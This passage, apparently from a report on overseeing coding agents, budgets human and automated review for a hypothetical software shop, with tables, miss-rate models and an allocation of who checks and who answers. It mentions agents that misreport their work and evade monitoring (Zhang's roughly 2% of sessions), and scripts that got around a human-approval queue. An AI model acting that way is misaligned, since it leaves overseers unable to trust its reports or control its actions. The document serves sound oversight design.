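| Who checks | Dangerous actions stopped per day | Let through per day | Human reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| People approve every action | 0.27 | 1.73 | 20,000 |
| Automated reviewer | 1.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Automated reviewer, then people on everything it allows | 1.79 | 0.21 | About 19,900 |

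The figure for people may be too high. Each engineer would get 5,000 prompts a day, and answering them at five seconds each would take nearly seven hours. Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and at that rate the engineers would stop one dangerous command every ten days. The engineers might do better than the testers, though, because the database is their own.

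Adding people behind the automated reviewer would stop about one more dangerous action every 88 days, and each would take about 1.75 million reviews and 2,400 hours to stop. The shop should therefore leave routine authorization to the automated reviewer. The reviewer still lets a dangerous action through about every four and a half days, so the engineers need to use their 80 decisions where they can do more good.

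### Spending 80 careful decisions

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats escalation as a decision with a budget. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the shop's automated reviewer wrongly blocks about 80 actions a day, and escalating them all would use up the whole budget. The shop instead returns blocked actions to the agent, as Claude Code does, so a false alarm usually leads only to a retry.

| Use | Decisions per day | What the shop gets |
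|---|---|---|
| Plans | 30 | About 12 plans sent back for changes |
| Irreversible actions | 25 | One more dangerous action stopped every 18 to 176 days |
| Audits of finished work | 20 | One faulty piece of work found about every six days |
| Escalations and planted tests | 5 | Help for stuck agents, and a measure of how well the engineers review |

The engineers can skip the ten plans that most resemble earlier work and read the other 30. If they reject 39% of those, as Claude Code users do, they will reject about 12. Some rejections will only reflect a change of mind, but each plan guides about 500 actions, so reading 30 plans gives the engineers some influence over 15,000 of the day's 20,000 actions.

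An approved plan also helps the automated checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside specification can only compare code with itself. Given the plan, the reviewer can check whether the agent is doing what the engineer approved.

The estimate for irreversible actions depends on two guesses. The first is that the 25 actions include half of the day's dangerous ones. That would be one dangerous action a day, and the automated reviewer would let through an average of 0.11 a day. The second is the share of these missed actions that the engineers catch. If a prompt that lists the action's effects lets them catch half, they stop one every 18 days, after about 450 reviews. If they catch only 5%, like Anthropic's testers, they stop one every 176 days, after about 4,400 reviews.

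Even 4,400 reviews is about 400 times fewer than 1.75 million. Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that half of the danger lies in 25 actions. The shop can check this assumption by looking at which kinds of action its automated reviewer has correctly blocked. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto already does something similar. He leaves auto mode for sessions that touch live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand.

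For the audits, suppose 2% of finished work is faulty, about the rate at which Zhang found severe misreports. Each day's random sample of 20 pieces contains 0.4 faulty ones on average, and the engineers find 39% of those. After 19 working days they will have reviewed 380 pieces, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If only 0.1% of the work were faulty, they would need 380 working days for the same chance, so the budget is large enough to monitor common faults but not rare ones.

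Software can do some of the auditing. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that code changes left entirely to the agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 in changes written only by people. The agent may not be the cause of the gap, because people may choose different projects for the two ways of working. If each piece of work adds 100 lines, the shop's agents would introduce about nine such flaws a day. The study counted flaws with a scanning program, and the shop can run one on all 200 pieces. The engineers should look for what the scanner can't recognize, such as a refund that goes to the wrong customer.

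The last five human decisions cover agents that the automated reviewer has blocked several times in a row, alarms from the monitoring model that a second model rates as serious, and planted tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each escalation include what is at stake, a question the person can answer in one line, the options, a recommended option, and the reason the system can't decide.

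The exact split is a matter of judgment, because no single scale measures both a better plan and a blocked deletion. But spreading the budget evenly is easy to reject, because engineers who checked 80 randomly chosen actions a day would see a dangerous one that the automated reviewer had missed about once every five years.

### Keeping the decisions careful

This allocation assumes that the engineers will keep making their 20 daily decisions carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

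Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which suggests that they were looking less closely. The researchers recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

Care with one kind of decision doesn't guarantee care with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so telling engineers about past incidents may not be enough to make them more careful.

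The shop should therefore test each kind of decision separately. If it plants two harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the irreversible actions each working day, it will have 40 results in a month. If the engineers catch 20 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 35% and 65%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show whether they catch closer to half of dangerous actions or one in twenty.

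The engineers also need practice at the work itself. Suppose each engineer spends half a day every two weeks repairing something with the agents switched off, and each half-day takes the time of ten careful decisions. Over a month, the four engineers give up 80 of their 1,600 decisions, or 5%. They take turns so that three are always available.

### Who decides and who answers

The head of engineering sets the automated reviewer's rules, the number of agents and the size of the review budget. She should write the rules for each type of action instead of leaving them to each engineer. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave agents varied much more between developers than between activities.

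*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority for one type of action at a time. Hundreds of successful server restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords. An agent that has earned permission to restart the shop's servers would still have to ask before doing anything to the payment system.

Each engineer needs the power to stop any agent, and the company should check that stopping works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a queue built to hold actions for human approval and reports the later discovery that some scripts could get around it. A good test is to refuse a real request and see whether the action happens anyway.

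An engineer is responsible for a plan or irreversible action she approved if she had enough time and information. The head of engineering is responsible for dangerous actions that the automated reviewer lets through, because she chose the reviewer and decided that nobody would check its decisions. No engineer should audit work done under a plan she approved. The auditors should also report to the company's owner, since their findings may reflect badly on the head of engineering.

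### Changing one assumption at a time

| Changed assumption | Result | Effect on the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| The automated reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions | One gets through every three days | None |
| The automated reviewer misses 81% | 1.6 get through a day | More human review of irreversible actions, and fewer permissions for agents |
| Dangerous actions are ten times as common | 2.2 get through a day | Same checkers, but fewer agents or permissions |
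| Every false alarm stops work until an engineer answers | 80 interruptions a day | A less strict reviewer for reversible actions |
| People's misses are unrelated to the reviewer's | Human review of everything stops one more dangerous action every 33 days | None |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's early test on 52 real cases, and the 81% from Ji and colleagues' deliberately vague server tasks. Even a reviewer that missed 81% would stop 0.38 dangerous actions a day, more than people approving every action would. That comparison is loose because nobody tested people on the same vague tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the reviewer also blocked 19.8% of legitimate actions on those tasks. At that rate, the shop would get nearly 4,000 false alarms a day.

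With a reviewer that weak, about seven times as many dangerous actions would reach the engineers who check irreversible actions. The company should move decisions from plans and audits to that check. It should also state its limits more clearly, because vague requests caused many of the misses.

The higher base rate is plausible. Zhang found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of sessions. If each of the shop's 200 daily pieces of work were a session, that would be four a day. But almost half of Zhang's cases came from one user, and evading a check is not always dangerous. Even at ten times the base rate, having people review every action would stop only about one additional dangerous action every nine days, which is less than taking permissions away from the agents would achieve.

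A company is most likely to go wrong in its assumptions about false alarms. The automated reviewer prevents 1.78 misses a day and causes 80 false alarms, so by the expected-cost criterion it is worth having only if a miss does more than about 45 times as much harm as a false alarm. Turan assumes that letting through the worst kind of action does 50 times as much. At that ratio, the expected cost of errors is 91 units a day with the reviewer and 100 with no checker. For the shop, a false alarm delays an agent by a few seconds and a lost database could cost a fortune, so the reviewer is easily worth having. The case for it would be weaker if each false alarm held up a release.

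To see how much shared misses matter, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula for two checkers with miss rates *a* and *b*:

*P(both miss) = a·b + ρ·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. If two equally good checkers have a correlation of 1, the second catches nothing that the first misses.

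In Anthropic's experiment, the correlation between people's misses and the automated reviewer's works out to only about 0.09. People added little mainly because they missed most dangerous commands, whether or not the reviewer had caught them. Even if their misses were unrelated to the reviewer's, it would take about 670,000 human reviews to stop one more dangerous action.

Correlation matters much more if the shop is considering a second automated reviewer that also misses 11%.

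| Correlation between the two reviewers' misses | The second reviewer stops one more dangerous action every |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 days |
| 0.5 | 10 days |
| 0.9 | 51 days |

In most of this range, adding a second automated reviewer works much better than having people check everything, though it could double the false alarms. The shop should choose a reviewer built on a different company's model. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, without measuring it, that when an auditor and an agent come from the same model family, 90% of the auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent.

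Whether people's errors are independent of a machine's needs measuring too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this is an empirical question, and that badly organized review can easily destroy the independence. The shop might destroy it by showing engineers the automated reviewer's verdict before they have formed their own.

### A hospital and a payments firm

In a hospital, far more actions are hard to undo. Suppose a hospital's agents also take 20,000 actions a day, and 5% of them, such as ordering a drug, could do permanent harm. If each clinician can carefully review 20 actions a day, the hospital would need 50 clinicians for those 1,000 actions. It would probably have to run fewer agents or limit them to preparing drafts.

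The hospital would also have to worry more about difficult cases that both its clinicians and its AI get wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. It proposes testing clinicians and AI on the same cases to see how far their errors overlap, but reports no trial of this in a working hospital.

A payments firm often learns that a payment was fraudulent when a customer later disputes the charge. For this reason, Turan excludes bank fraud from his argument about subjective risk, and says a bank can compare the person's and the machine's decisions with what turned out to be true and use whichever is more accurate. But the firm will seldom learn whether a payment it blocked was honest unless it investigates or lets through a few small payments it would otherwise block. It can also hold a suspicious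 payment for an hour, which gives more time for review than there is once a database has been deleted.

The firm should pay attention to how well people resolve the cases that AI flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI-assisted review of errors in the main US food-aid program. When staff also reviewed some unflagged cases, failing to correct flagged errors did more harm than failing to flag errors, because nobody rechecked flagged cases. The difference was small, with 24 jurisdictions meeting the error-rate target in the first scenario and 25 in the second. Even so, a second review of the largest flagged payments would be an inexpensive safeguard.

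### The shop's allocation

| Function | Who performs it | Who holds authority | Who answers for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals and limits | Managers, with drafts from agents | The owner | The manager who set the goal | An argument about whose goals they are, not an experiment |
| Approving plans | Engineers, 30 a day | Engineers | The engineer who approved the plan | Moderate: people often reject plans, but nobody knows how many bad ones they catch |
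| Detecting anomalies | A monitoring model | Head of engineering | Head of engineering | Strong that people watch poorly, weaker that models notice unfamiliar failures |
| Authorizing routine actions | Automated reviewer | Head of engineering | Head of engineering | Fairly strong, but the main experiment comes from the company that sells the reviewer |
| Authorizing irreversible actions | Automated reviewer, then engineers, 25 a day | Engineers | The engineer who approved the action, if she had time and information | Weak: nobody has measured careful review with full information |
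| Auditing finished work | A scanning program on everything, engineers on 20 pieces a day | The owner | The owner | Moderate: sound sampling mathematics, but a detection rate from 36 programmers |
| Testing the checkers | Someone outside the engineering team | The owner | The owner | Strong that planted tests measure misses, mixed that they improve attention |
| Practicing unaided work | Engineers, half a day every two weeks | Head of engineering | Head of engineering | Weak: the evidence comes from other kinds of work |
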